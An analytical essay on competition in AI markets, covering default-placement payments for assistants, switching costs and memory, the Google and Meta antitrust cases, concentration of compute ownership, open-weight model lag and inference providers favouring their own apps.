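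The comparison with search is weakest on revenue. Another search costs Google little and may bring in ad money, while every answer from an assistant uses inference compute and many users pay nothing. If an assistant earned $5 per user a year and cost $8 to run, winning a default would lose money, and the assistant's own earnings could not fund the bid. The bidders would then be companies with profits from other businesses or with patient investors. Scott Morton suggests that Google may be able to handle this problem more easily than its newer rivals. Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year for Gemini, whereas in search Google pays Apple, though Scott Morton points out that Google could make up the difference in its much larger search payments.

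Ramzanali and Thayer argue that profits from an unlawful search monopoly paid for Google's position in AI. Google set up its first deep-learning team in 2011 and bought the research start-up DeepMind for $650 million in 2014. In 2017, eight of its staff published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. To get people to use its AI, Google put AI summaries above its search results, where they reached billions of people at once.

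This history also contains some evidence against the theory. Despite its money, research and distribution, Google was unprepared for ChatGPT in 2022, as Ramzanali and Thayer acknowledge. It had published the transformer paper, so anyone could use the idea. The history does show that a company with enough money and users can start late and still compete.

It is less clear how much an assistant improves as more people use it. Scott Morton writes that Google "may learn" from its users in ways that improve both the training of its models and how they behave in use. A search engine gets a fairly clear signal, because thousands of people type the same query and most click on the same result. A conversation gives a weaker signal, since a user who stops typing may be satisfied or may have given up. An assistant that acts inside apps could learn more, because it can detect whether someone kept a restaurant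 booking or rewrote an email before sending it. Access to apps therefore makes an assistant more useful now and may also improve it over time.

Assistants could also add links that search never had, such as memory. Changing search engines takes about as much effort after five years as after a day. But an assistant that has learned about someone's family, diet and unfinished projects over a year of use is harder to replace, so the switching cost (σ in Hovenkamp's formula) grows with use. The user could reduce that cost by exporting the memories to another assistant, if the company allows it and the other assistant can use them.

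The need for permission can also discourage switching. People have to let an assistant read their messages or spend their money, and they may not want to grant that permission again to a second one. Scott Morton notes that platforms have defeated past remedies with repeated warnings and requests for consent. To keep users from switching, a company that controls a phone's software could make rival assistants ask for permission more often than its own.

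### One phone per person

All of this gives power to the owner of the operating system because most people carry only one phone. If everyone carried both an iPhone and an Android phone, an assistant that Apple shut out could reach the same people through their Android phones, and Apple's permission would not matter much.

Because people typically have one phone, Apple's permission to reach iPhone users is valuable to makers of AI assistants even if phone makers compete hard. A phone maker with a tenth of the market controls access to its own customers as completely as one with half of it. Buyers can choose another phone next time, but few people choose a phone for the assistants it allows. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. Hovenkamp applies the same idea to search advertising. Most people use one search engine, so an advertiser that wants to reach all of them has to buy ads on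 each engine.

How tight the bottleneck is depends on what people use assistants for. People who work on a laptop can open any assistant in a browser, and may keep using the same one on their phones out of habit. But an assistant that answers calls or reads out messages while someone is driving can do only what the phone's operating system allows. Scott Morton's argument is strongest for this second kind of use, which she expects to become central to how people use their devices.

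### Acting before a market tips

People who hold this view want governments to act before a market tips, that is, before one company gets so far ahead that it is likely to take nearly all of the market. This is partly because acting afterward has been slow. Scott Morton writes that American and European authorities spent more than a decade trying to discipline Google's conduct in search, largely without success.

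The bidding example also suggests that a small rule early on might do what would later take a large one. Suppose the incumbent started out earning $22 per user and the rival $20. Their highest bids would be $11 and $10 per phone, and a phone maker that slightly preferred the rival's product might well choose it. Once the loop has raised the incumbent's earnings to $50 per user, the gap between the highest bids is $15 per phone.

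The third argument concerns investors. Scott Morton and Heidhues argue that new search companies can't raise money without knowing whether they will be able to reach users. They add that a late cap on Google's payments might take effect after the market had tipped, when a deal with a rival search engine would be worth very little. Scott Morton argues more hopefully that founders and investors have a reason to go to Europe if the law there guarantees every assistant the same access to Android that Google's own has. So far, there seems to be little sign that uncertainty about access has scared investors away from AI. Mehta found that money was flowing into it at an "astonishing" rate. The uncertainty may still deter investment in small companies but matter little for the largest laboratories.

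They also disagree with Mehta about what the arrival of AI means for search. He hoped that AI companies with better products would compete for defaults, and treated this as a reason for caution. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief* (2026) argues that he should have hurried instead, because a change in technology gives newcomers a rare opening that Google's payments could close. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Robust Google Search Antitrust Remedies for an Uncertain AI Future* complains that Google has used uncertainty about AI to cast doubt on enforcement.

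Uncertainty still makes early intervention risky, because a regulator may act against a monopoly that would never have formed. Scott Morton accepts that AI services, with Gemini, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the market, arguably face stronger competition today than search did when Google signed its first exclusive contracts. She takes this as a reason to act while there are still rivals to protect, but it could also be evidence that the loop is weak.

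Scott Morton's preferred rule would do limited damage if she turned out to be wrong, because it requires Google to share functions it has already built and doesn't choose a winner or set a price. But the rule already has a downside for iPhone owners in Europe, where Apple has held back its new Siri and blames the Digital Markets Act. Scott Morton thinks Apple may lose customers there if Android phones offer a wider choice of assistants.

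### Payment as ordinary competition

Google replies that all this describes a company winning customers. Cereal makers also pay supermarkets for good shelf space, and shoppers can still choose another brand. Google's *Appellant-Cross-Appellee's Initial Principal Brief* (2026) says that Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, chose Google because "it gave their users the best experience" and because they stood to earn the most. On Google's account, rivals were free to bid, and its payments are unlawful only if they would stop a rival with a better product or offer from winning.

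The American Antitrust Institute answers that Google's ability to pay the most comes from its monopoly and doesn't show that its product is better. It argues that a manufacturer can usually pay distributors less when they all want to stock its product, so a company with the best search engine and more than 80% of the market should have been able to pay Apple very little. The institute believes Google paid so much to share its monopoly profit with the companies best placed to help a competitor, so that they would have a stake in keeping the monopoly. It compares the payments with those in *FTC v. Actavis*, a 2013 Supreme Court case in which a drug company had paid potential makers of cheaper copies to stay off the market for a time.

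I don't think the size of the payments proves this. In the bidding example, the incumbent pays just over $10 because the rival would have paid $10, as in any auction. The drug company paid its potential competitors, whereas Google mostly pays distributors. Apple may be an exception, since it could build its own search engine, and Hovenkamp considers whether Google's payments discourage it from doing so.

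The institute's other answer is more convincing. Google would require the government to show that a rival would have won the default if Google had not paid for it. The longer an exclusionary deal has worked, the harder that is to prove. After more than ten years of payments, nobody can know, because the rivals that might have won had too few users to become good, and others never started. Such a requirement would also encourage monopolists to act against competitors earlier, as the appeals court said in the Microsoft case in 2001.

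That is a good reason not to require such proof in court, but it doesn't tell us how many people use Google because it is the default. Mehta counted about half of American searches as going through defaults covered by Google's contracts. ICLE objects that this is the wrong way to measure foreclosure, because people who use a default might have chosen it anyway.

The example shows that the objection is right. Of every 100 buyers, 90 use the incumbent, 50 because they keep the default and 40 because they prefer it. If only 5 kept the default and 85 preferred the incumbent, 90 would still use it, so search counts would be the same. But the payments would be smaller, because the rival would bid no more than $1 per phone and the incumbent would have little reason to pay much more. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022, and Hovenkamp infers from payments on that scale that defaults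 must change the choices of an appreciable number of people.

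## The case that AI markets will stay open to new firms

People who expect AI markets to stay open can accept that making a product the default leads some people to use it. They doubt that the advantage lasts, because a company that falls behind on quality will lose its users, even if its product is the default on their phones. They also doubt that having more chips gives a company a lasting advantage, because a competitor can raise money to buy or rent them. Economists call a market contestable if newcomers can enter easily enough to keep existing firms in check, even if one of them is very large.

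In terms of Hovenkamp's model of search defaults, AI markets would stay open to new firms only if the cost of switching (σ) were small and what a company learns from its users (η) mattered little compared with what it gains by training a better model. The research so far is mostly about switching.

Google makes this argument about its own position. Mulholland (2026), a Google vice president, wrote in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that people use Google because they want to, and that the trial court had overlooked rapid innovation and competition from "well-funded start-ups". Google told the appeals court that it had won "fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Google's example is Mozilla, which made Yahoo the default search engine in Firefox in 2014 and later went back to Google because users wanted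 it. This is good evidence that a much worse default loses users, but weaker evidence about a slightly worse one. Firefox users are also unusual, since most of them had already replaced the browser that came with their computer.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a non-profit law firm that promotes free enterprise, supports Google in the appeal. It objects that Judge Mehta's order covers generative AI, which the trial on Google's liability never examined. It also points out that Mehta found Google had no "distinct advantage" in generative AI, and that OpenAI reported a market share of about 85%. So control of Android and Chrome had not given Google the lead in assistants by 2025. But a market in which one company has 85% isn't obviously open, and the figure supports the case for openness only if that share proves easy to lose.

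The argument also depends on capital. Mehta's finding that money was pouring into AI suggests that newcomers can pay for chips and cover losses while they build a product or bid for placement on phones. But very few start-ups could take on anything like Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in compute commitments.

### How developers switch

The most detailed evidence on switching comes from developers, who pay each time their software calls a model. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives them hundreds of models through one connection, so changing models takes very little work. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenRouter's prices and usage up to December 2025 with company-level records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

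Much of the evidence fits a contestable market. During 2025 the number of models on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of organisations making them rose from 43 to 85. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year. None of the ten most popular models in December, which handled about 60% of usage, had existed in February. The price of a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years.

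Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and attributed nearly all of the fall to better software and model design rather than cheaper chips. That share is a residual, meaning whatever the measured causes left unexplained. Du also tracked the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' market shares and is 10,000 for a monopoly. It fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is like going from just over two equal firms to nearly five.

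But some of the turnover happened within companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rival models barely changed. A list of the leading models therefore changes faster than a list of the leading companies. Most of the new organisations on OpenRouter made open-weight models. The number of organisations making closed models, which only the developer and its chosen partners can run, stayed at ten from April to December.

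Many developers didn't respond much to price either. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet their share of usage rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Several companies often compete to run the same open-weight model, so its price changes frequently. Makers of closed models rarely change a model's price after launch.

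Fradkin (2025) noticed a similar puzzle in an earlier analysis, *Demand for LLMs*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of input (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9% on a coding test, against 60.4% for Claude, but developers kept using Claude more than Gemini. Gemini had been out for less than three weeks, with limits on use at first, and developers may have had good reasons to prefer Claude that the test didn't measure. Still, a company whose customers won't leave for a cheaper product with better scores has some market power, even if it isn't a bottleneck.

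In Azure's records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month grew from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent more than 90% of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think the firms were mainly experimenting with the other models. These figures are weak evidence about loyalty to a company. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so a firm with two models may have had two from OpenAI, and a firm that used one model on Azure and Claude through Amazon would have counted as a single-model firm. OpenRouter's customers probably switch more than most, because they chose a service built for changing models.

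Usage can be concentrated even where anyone with enough chips can enter. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models that cloud companies host for customers. In late 2025, five model families accounted for 87.4% of demand, and customers kept using older versions after newer ones came out.

### How consumers switch

There is much less evidence about people who use an assistant on their phone. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed 388 users of AI chat services in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which services they had used, 82.4% had used at least two in the previous six months and 52.9% had used at least three. Satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek was too similar to rank them. The researchers concluded that switching costs are negligible.

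The evidence doesn't support that conclusion for the general public. The researchers recruited mostly through technology groups on Reddit and professional networks, and four in five respondents used AI chat daily or almost daily. The researchers also counted anyone who tried a second assistant once in six months as a user of two. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who came to it from a competitor. Habit may explain the gap, as the researchers think, or people who have already left one assistant may be harder to please.

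The survey also didn't measure what people lose by leaving an assistant that has stored a lot about them. Developers face a version of this problem that is easier to measure. A model has to process the whole conversation again with each new message, but providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared sending the same conversation to a DeepSeek model that had it cached and to a Qwen model that did not. The first request to Qwen cost about 13 times as much as staying with DeepSeek for a 10,000-token conversation, and about 26 times as much for a 200,000-token one.

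This penalty applies only to the first request, because the new provider then has a cache too. It also disappears if the old provider no longer has the conversation cached. In that case, moving to Qwen cost 44% to 47% less than sending everything to DeepSeek again. A developer who switches partway through a long conversation gives up a discount, but can switch cheaply once the cache expires. A consumer assistant's memories do not necessarily expire this way.

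### Meta and the arrival of TikTok

Those who expect AI markets to stay open to new firms can point to the monopoly case against Meta. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta did not have a monopoly in social media, finding that new rivals had eroded its dominance before the judgment (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025).

The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, which the agency had allowed at the time. It argued that Meta's apps competed only with Snapchat and a small service called MeWe in a market for keeping up with friends and family. By the trial in spring 2025, more than 170 million Americans used TikTok each month, though it had arrived in the United States in 2018. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking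 at posts from friends. Both apps had come to show mostly recommended videos, like TikTok.

Whether TikTok belonged in the market depended on whether people used it in place of Meta's apps. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, tested this on 6,000 people. He tracked their phone use for four weeks, then paid a randomly chosen group $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. That group cut its use by about two-thirds.

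List then worked out where the time went. Someone who already watches a lot of YouTube will watch more of it in any spare hour, so he divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of people's time. A ratio well above 1 suggests that people treat the app as a substitute. For those avoiding Instagram, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat. List also studied India's 2020 ban on TikTok. Nine months later, Indians were spending 150% more time on Instagram, compared with about 25% more in a weighted average of other countries that had matched India before the ban.

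Boasberg counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, which left Meta with about 30% of the time people spent in the market. If YouTube is excluded, Meta's share was 54%, still below the level at which American courts usually find a monopoly. The usual test is whether enough users would leave after a small, lasting rise in price or fall in quality, and he acknowledged that none of the experiments measured a change that small.

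The government's answer is mainly about timing. The law under which the FTC sought its injunction covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the antitrust laws, so Boasberg required proof that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the judgment. He did not decide whether it had one in 2020, when the FTC sued. MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta* reports that the FTC says it only had to prove Meta had a monopoly when it sued. Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) quotes the agency's spokesman as saying that Meta's power was "on full display" in 2020. The FTC was still pressing the appeal in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). If Boasberg's reading stands, the FTC will struggle to win AI cases, because a market that changes every few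 months can look very different after five years in court.

The case gives only partial support to the view that markets correct themselves. TikTok did become a rival that few people had expected, and Boasberg notes that his 2021 and 2022 opinions on whether to dismiss the case never mentioned it. But Meta's share fell slowly. One expert put it at 58% in 2022 and another at 54% in 2025, in a market that included TikTok but not YouTube. Meta's projected rate of return rose as its apps came to resemble TikTok. Boasberg thought this counted against the FTC's theory that Meta's profits came from a monopoly over sharing with friends, but it also means the new competition had not made Meta less profitable.

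TikTok works fully as an ordinary app and needed nothing from Meta to reach people, an advantage that a new assistant may lack.

### How the argument could turn out to be wrong

Web search also looked open at first. AltaVista and Yahoo were popular before Google overtook them, and people could leave any of the three by typing a different address, but Google then kept its lead. The leader often changes in the early years of a market, whether or not one company later takes most of it, so we can't use the data on AI models from 2025 to predict which will happen in AI. Those who expect AI markets to stay open can reply that Google stayed ahead because it was best, and that AI is different because a rival can improve by training a new model without first winning users.

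The number of models on sale is not a reliable sign of openness either, because a few platforms may decide which ones people see. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) describes a market in which two platforms each choose one model and users go to the platform that suits them better. In the paper's example, one model is best for half of the users and another is best for the rest. With one of these models on each platform, the average quality users get is 0.85. When a third model arrives that is good for everybody, both platforms adopt it and the average falls to 0.84. The loss is tiny, and the researchers built the example to show that it can happen, but users end up with less choice after a new model enters.

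The most telling evidence would come from a default assistant that is clearly worse than a free alternative. If most of its initial users were still using it a year later, the claim that inferior defaults lose users would be hard to maintain. Someone could test this sooner with a version of List's experiment, by paying a random group to use a different assistant for a month and then stopping the payments. If many of them kept the new assistant, something other than preference had kept them on the default.

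Researchers could also check whether people who have used an assistant for years are less likely to switch to a better one than recent users are, after accounting for the fact that satisfied users stay longer anyway. If the gap remained, and shrank when people could take their stored memories with them, memory would be a switching cost. That would count against the argument that AI markets will stay open, as would large payments for placement, for the reason Hovenkamp gives about search.

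The number of companies making closed models stopped growing in 2025 even though investment was plentiful, so money alone may not be enough to enter the market. If that number fell and the remaining companies raised their prices without losing many customers, neither cheap open-weight models nor the threat of new entrants would be constraining them.

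## Whether scarce compute gives lasting market power

A shortage of compute may keep even well-funded firms out of the market, which would let the owners of chips influence who competes. Training may cost too much for newcomers, a few firms control the supply of chips, cloud companies rent capacity to laboratories they compete with, and some suppliers own stakes in their customers. How long this power lasts depends on how much of it comes from the current building boom.

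### The cost of being first

A company that wants to make a leading model has to pay for many experiments as well as the final training run. One run of 10²⁶ operations might cost a few hundred million dollars, which many investors could provide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half to serve users. In 2024, experiments took up more of its research compute than final training runs did. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which suggests that it spent something like $8 billion on research and training compute in 2025.

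That $8 billion is a fixed cost, so it is the same however many customers OpenAI has. Spread over a billion users, it comes to $8 each. A newcomer that matched the research and had 50 million users would need $160 from each of them, or investors willing to cover the difference for years.

Companies willing to release a similar model a few months later use much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model released less than four months later, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴, roughly a sixteenth as much and well below the EU's threshold. On Epoch's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5. Epoch marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative, and neither figure includes compute used for experiments, but the gap in compute is still far larger than the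 gap in scores.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, so they must have bought more than 71% of the chips sold in between. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022 to Google alone. About three-quarters of Google's capacity consists of TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

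The companies that train the best-known models often do not own the chips they use. The table gives the compute each laboratory used in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents, and the sources of supply described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents used | Main source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Parent company |
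| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Parent company, with some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

These are median estimates with wide ranges. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may have had more compute than OpenAI.

Anthropic rents chips from Google while Claude competes with Gemini. Google could in principle keep the newest chips for itself, offer Anthropic worse terms, or deliver late when supply is short. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic's prospectus ties roughly $400 billion of its compute commitments, about half the total, to Google's TPUs. Anthropic therefore depends heavily on Google's chips, but Google also has a strong reason to treat Anthropic well, because it would otherwise lose one of its largest customers.

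The laboratories have been adding suppliers. OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, and Oracle is the first large cloud company other than Google to offer them, according to Parekh. SpaceX rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and even to Google. A supplier has less power over a laboratory that already runs its models on several kinds of chip, although moving a very large workload still takes time and engineering work.

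Cloud companies' investments in laboratories complicate their incentives. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested up to $5 billion in it. Suppose a cloud company owns 10% of a laboratory, and its own assistant takes $100 of profit from that laboratory. The cloud company is only $90 better off, because its stake has lost $10. A 10% stake therefore slightly reduces its reason to harm the laboratory and its reason to compete with it. The bigger effect may be on newcomers, who have to find investors on their own while the established laboratories receive money from the companies that supply their chips.

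Nvidia's position is getting harder to defend, at least in chip design. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments of TPU computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). That is more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) puts Google's planned output in the same range as Nvidia's projected shipments. Nvidia also depends on a few large buyers. Its top four or five customers made up about half of its data centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI.

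Competition between chip designers doesn't remove the bottleneck further up the supply chain. TSMC makes chips for both Google and Nvidia, using ASML's machines. A laboratory that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs still needs a share of the same factories' output.

### A stock of chips that ages quickly

Owning many chips today is a weaker advantage than it appears, because the industry is adding new ones so fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the chips sold in the latest year make up about 60% of all capacity ever sold. A company that stopped buying would soon have a small share, however many chips it started with.

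The five largest owners have kept buying compute. Their advantage is that profits from advertising, software and cloud services let them outspend everyone else year after year. A newcomer could overtake them only by raising money on a similar scale.

In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from June, Emberson and Sevilla found that demand for tokens also appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Supply is still growing, though. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends on more than the chips' raw speed. The shortage has spread to memory chips, which AI servers need in large quantities. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the high-speed memory that goes into AI chips, so even a laboratory with plenty of money may have to wait for it.

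The shortage may get worse for smaller developers. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, so OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the total supply by taking capacity that others would have used. If the leading laboratories come to use most of it, they can grow only as fast as the total supply, and everyone else will compete for a smaller share.

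### How far behind the followers are

A lead in compute gives market power only if it produces a model that customers can't get elsewhere. The best test is how long open-weight models take to catch up with it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind at its release a month earlier, and the gap grew each day because no better open-weight model came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models were between 71 and 130 days behind at release, with no clear trend from 2024 to 2026. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag behind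 the frontier could be longer.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and put it four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

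The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results probably better reflect what a customer would notice.

Whether a lead of a few months matters commercially depends on how quickly a laboratory can earn back its costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $300 million a month after running costs until another model matches it. A three-month lead would bring in $900 million, slightly less than the development cost, while a seven-month lead would bring in $2.1 billion. In practice a laboratory keeps many customers after its lead ends, just as many developers on OpenRouter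 kept paying for closed models despite much cheaper alternatives.

The most valuable customers may also want whatever only the newest model can do. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep opening up more valuable tasks, so open models are always catching up. Mozilla, which favours open models, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that they are good enough for tasks that take a person less than about eight hours, but that closed models stay ahead on longer tasks. A laboratory can charge a high price for new abilities until competition brings the price down, so over time its power moves from one set of tasks to the next. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's own graphics card matched the leading models within a year or less. A customer content with last year's abilities may therefore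 not need a cloud company.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are too large to run outside a data centre, and the large cloud companies host them alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open weights therefore weaken companies that train models much more than companies that own chips. If every model were free to download, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could still charge for running them, and competition among cloud companies would determine how much.

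### Learning from the leader

Followers can save a lot of money by learning from a stronger model, a method known as distillation. The follower sends the leader's model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. It doesn't have to work out by experiment what a good answer looks like, which is much of what the leader paid for. If the leader charges $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 4,000 tokens each would cost the follower $100,000, a tiny fraction of the leader's research budget.

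Distillation has limits. The follower needs a capable model of its own to start from, and it is hard to overtake a leader by copying its answers. Leaders can hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, block suspicious accounts and forbid distillation in their terms of service. They can also keep their best model private so that others can't distil it.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the open-weight progress depends on distillation. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full recipe for its training data. If distillation explains most of the progress, the leaders' spending is paying for their competitors' gains, and the followers would slow down if the leaders stopped selling access. If followers mostly rely on their own research, the competitive pressure on the leaders is more likely to last.

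Chinese companies provide some evidence that a shortage of chips doesn't stop companies from following the leaders. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, yet the best open-weight model is Chinese. But Chinese companies can rent chips abroad, and Epoch's estimates of what they own leave out smuggled chips, so they may have had more compute than the 10% suggests.

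### Selling to a company you compete with

A company that owns scarce inference capacity may be able to hold back competitors while still selling to them. Most businesses that build AI products buy inference from a laboratory, and the same laboratory often sells a product of its own to the same customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026), a short policy essay, describes how such a laboratory could disadvantage these businesses without changing its prices. It could answer their requests more slowly, let them process less text at once, or give them new features later. If its assistant chooses which outside services to use, it could send users to the laboratory's own services instead. Outsiders can't see how the laboratory orders its queue, and the laboratory can usually attribute a difference in service to limited capacity, safety or abuse prevention.

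Suppose a laboratory sells inference to a company whose coding tool competes with its own. The rival has 1,000 customers and pays the laboratory $10 a month for each, while the laboratory earns $40 a month from each customer of its own tool. If the laboratory slows the rival's responses and 100 of the rival's customers leave, 60 of them for the laboratory's tool, the laboratory loses $1,000 a month in fees but gains $2,400 from its new customers. But the rival may also start buying from another laboratory. The slowdown loses money once the rival has moved the work of more than 140 of its remaining 900 customers.

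Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, a paper with the same title, turns this into a formal model. One provider sells inference to a number of identical rivals and also competes with them. It first sets the price of access and the quality of service that each rival and its own app will receive. The rivals decide whether to buy, and every company then invests in its app and sets a price. Finally, users choose the app that gives them the best combination of quality and price. The provider gives its own app better service than its rivals when

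α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × ε / q

The left side is what the provider gains from a difference in quality, where α is how much of an app's quality depends on inference, m is the provider's profit margin on its own app, S is that app's share of users, and s is each rival's share. The right side is the access revenue the provider gives up, where p is what a rival pays for access, ρ is the probability that it buys, q is the quality of service it gets, and ε is how strongly its decision to buy depends on that quality. A high margin makes discrimination more attractive, while expensive access and rivals who can easily leave make it less attractive.

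However, the condition combines the provider's gain from improving its own app, which is ordinary competition, with its gain from making its rivals worse. If the provider has half of the users and 20 rivals share the other half, then 1 − S is 0.5 and s is 0.025, so about 95% of the left side comes from improving its own app. An auditor who found that a laboratory's own app was faster wouldn't know from this alone that the laboratory had held anyone back.

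The model also has only one provider, as Besanson acknowledges. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell inference to businesses, and software that sends requests to several laboratories makes it easier to leave any one of them. The model includes the possibility of switching only through ε. The single-provider assumption fits better when a company has built a product around one laboratory's features, because switching would then mean rebuilding and retesting the product.

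Besanson also assigns values to four companies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated gap in service is 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer product, while Microsoft gets no number. Besanson describes these as a comparison of risks rather than measurements, and several of the inputs are based on judgement. Besanson writes that readers can reconstruct the gaps by putting the listed values into the formula, but for Google, with 20 rivals, the formula gives at most about 0.05, not 0.27, whatever the market shares. The figures are therefore no guide to which company is most dangerous, though the reasoning about incentives still holds.

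That reasoning is most useful for a case like Anthropic's. Anthropic gets about 80% of its revenue from selling inference to businesses, so it would be foolish to annoy them to help its smaller consumer product. But Claude Code, its coding tool, competes with tools such as Cursor that buy access to Claude. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own tool.

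A company can gain by slowing down its customers' apps only if it sells inference and has an app of its own, so this strategy combines power over compute with power over distribution. The left side of the condition grows with the provider's own users and margin, which default settings and popular devices can increase. The right side shrinks when its rivals have nowhere else to buy inference. Google has both kinds of power, since a developer whose app runs on Android and uses Gemini depends on it for distribution and inference.

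The model sets no limit on the provider's capacity, so it leaves out one way a shortage makes the problem worse. If other customers are waiting for inference, a laboratory that drives away a rival that buys from it can sell the same capacity to someone else and lose almost nothing. The prospect of losing a paying customer restrains a laboratory most when it has spare capacity.

Besanson adds that a company can also discriminate by keeping its best model from most customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to about a dozen partners, including Google and Microsoft. Besanson accepts that safety can justify this, but argues that the resulting advantage lasts for as long as the company withholds the model. That seems too strong, because withholding a model doesn't stop other companies from training one as good. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came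 out the same month, and AISI counted both models among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

### Telling a shortage from lasting control

High prices and long waits can come from a temporary shortage or from a company that can exclude competitors indefinitely, and the difference should be clearest when supply catches up. If the price of renting a chip falls towards the cost of providing it as new data centres open, the earlier profits came from the shortage. If the price stays high while chips sit idle, the owners have market power. For memory chips, the equivalent test would be whether the three manufacturers expand production or keep it low while prices stay high.

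Figures on who buys the newest chips would be more informative than figures on who owns the most, because the five largest owners' share of total compute could keep rising for a while even if independent cloud companies had begun to win more of the new supply. Long exclusive contracts signed during the shortage could also turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one, since a laboratory committed to one supplier for ten years can't benefit from cheaper chips elsewhere.

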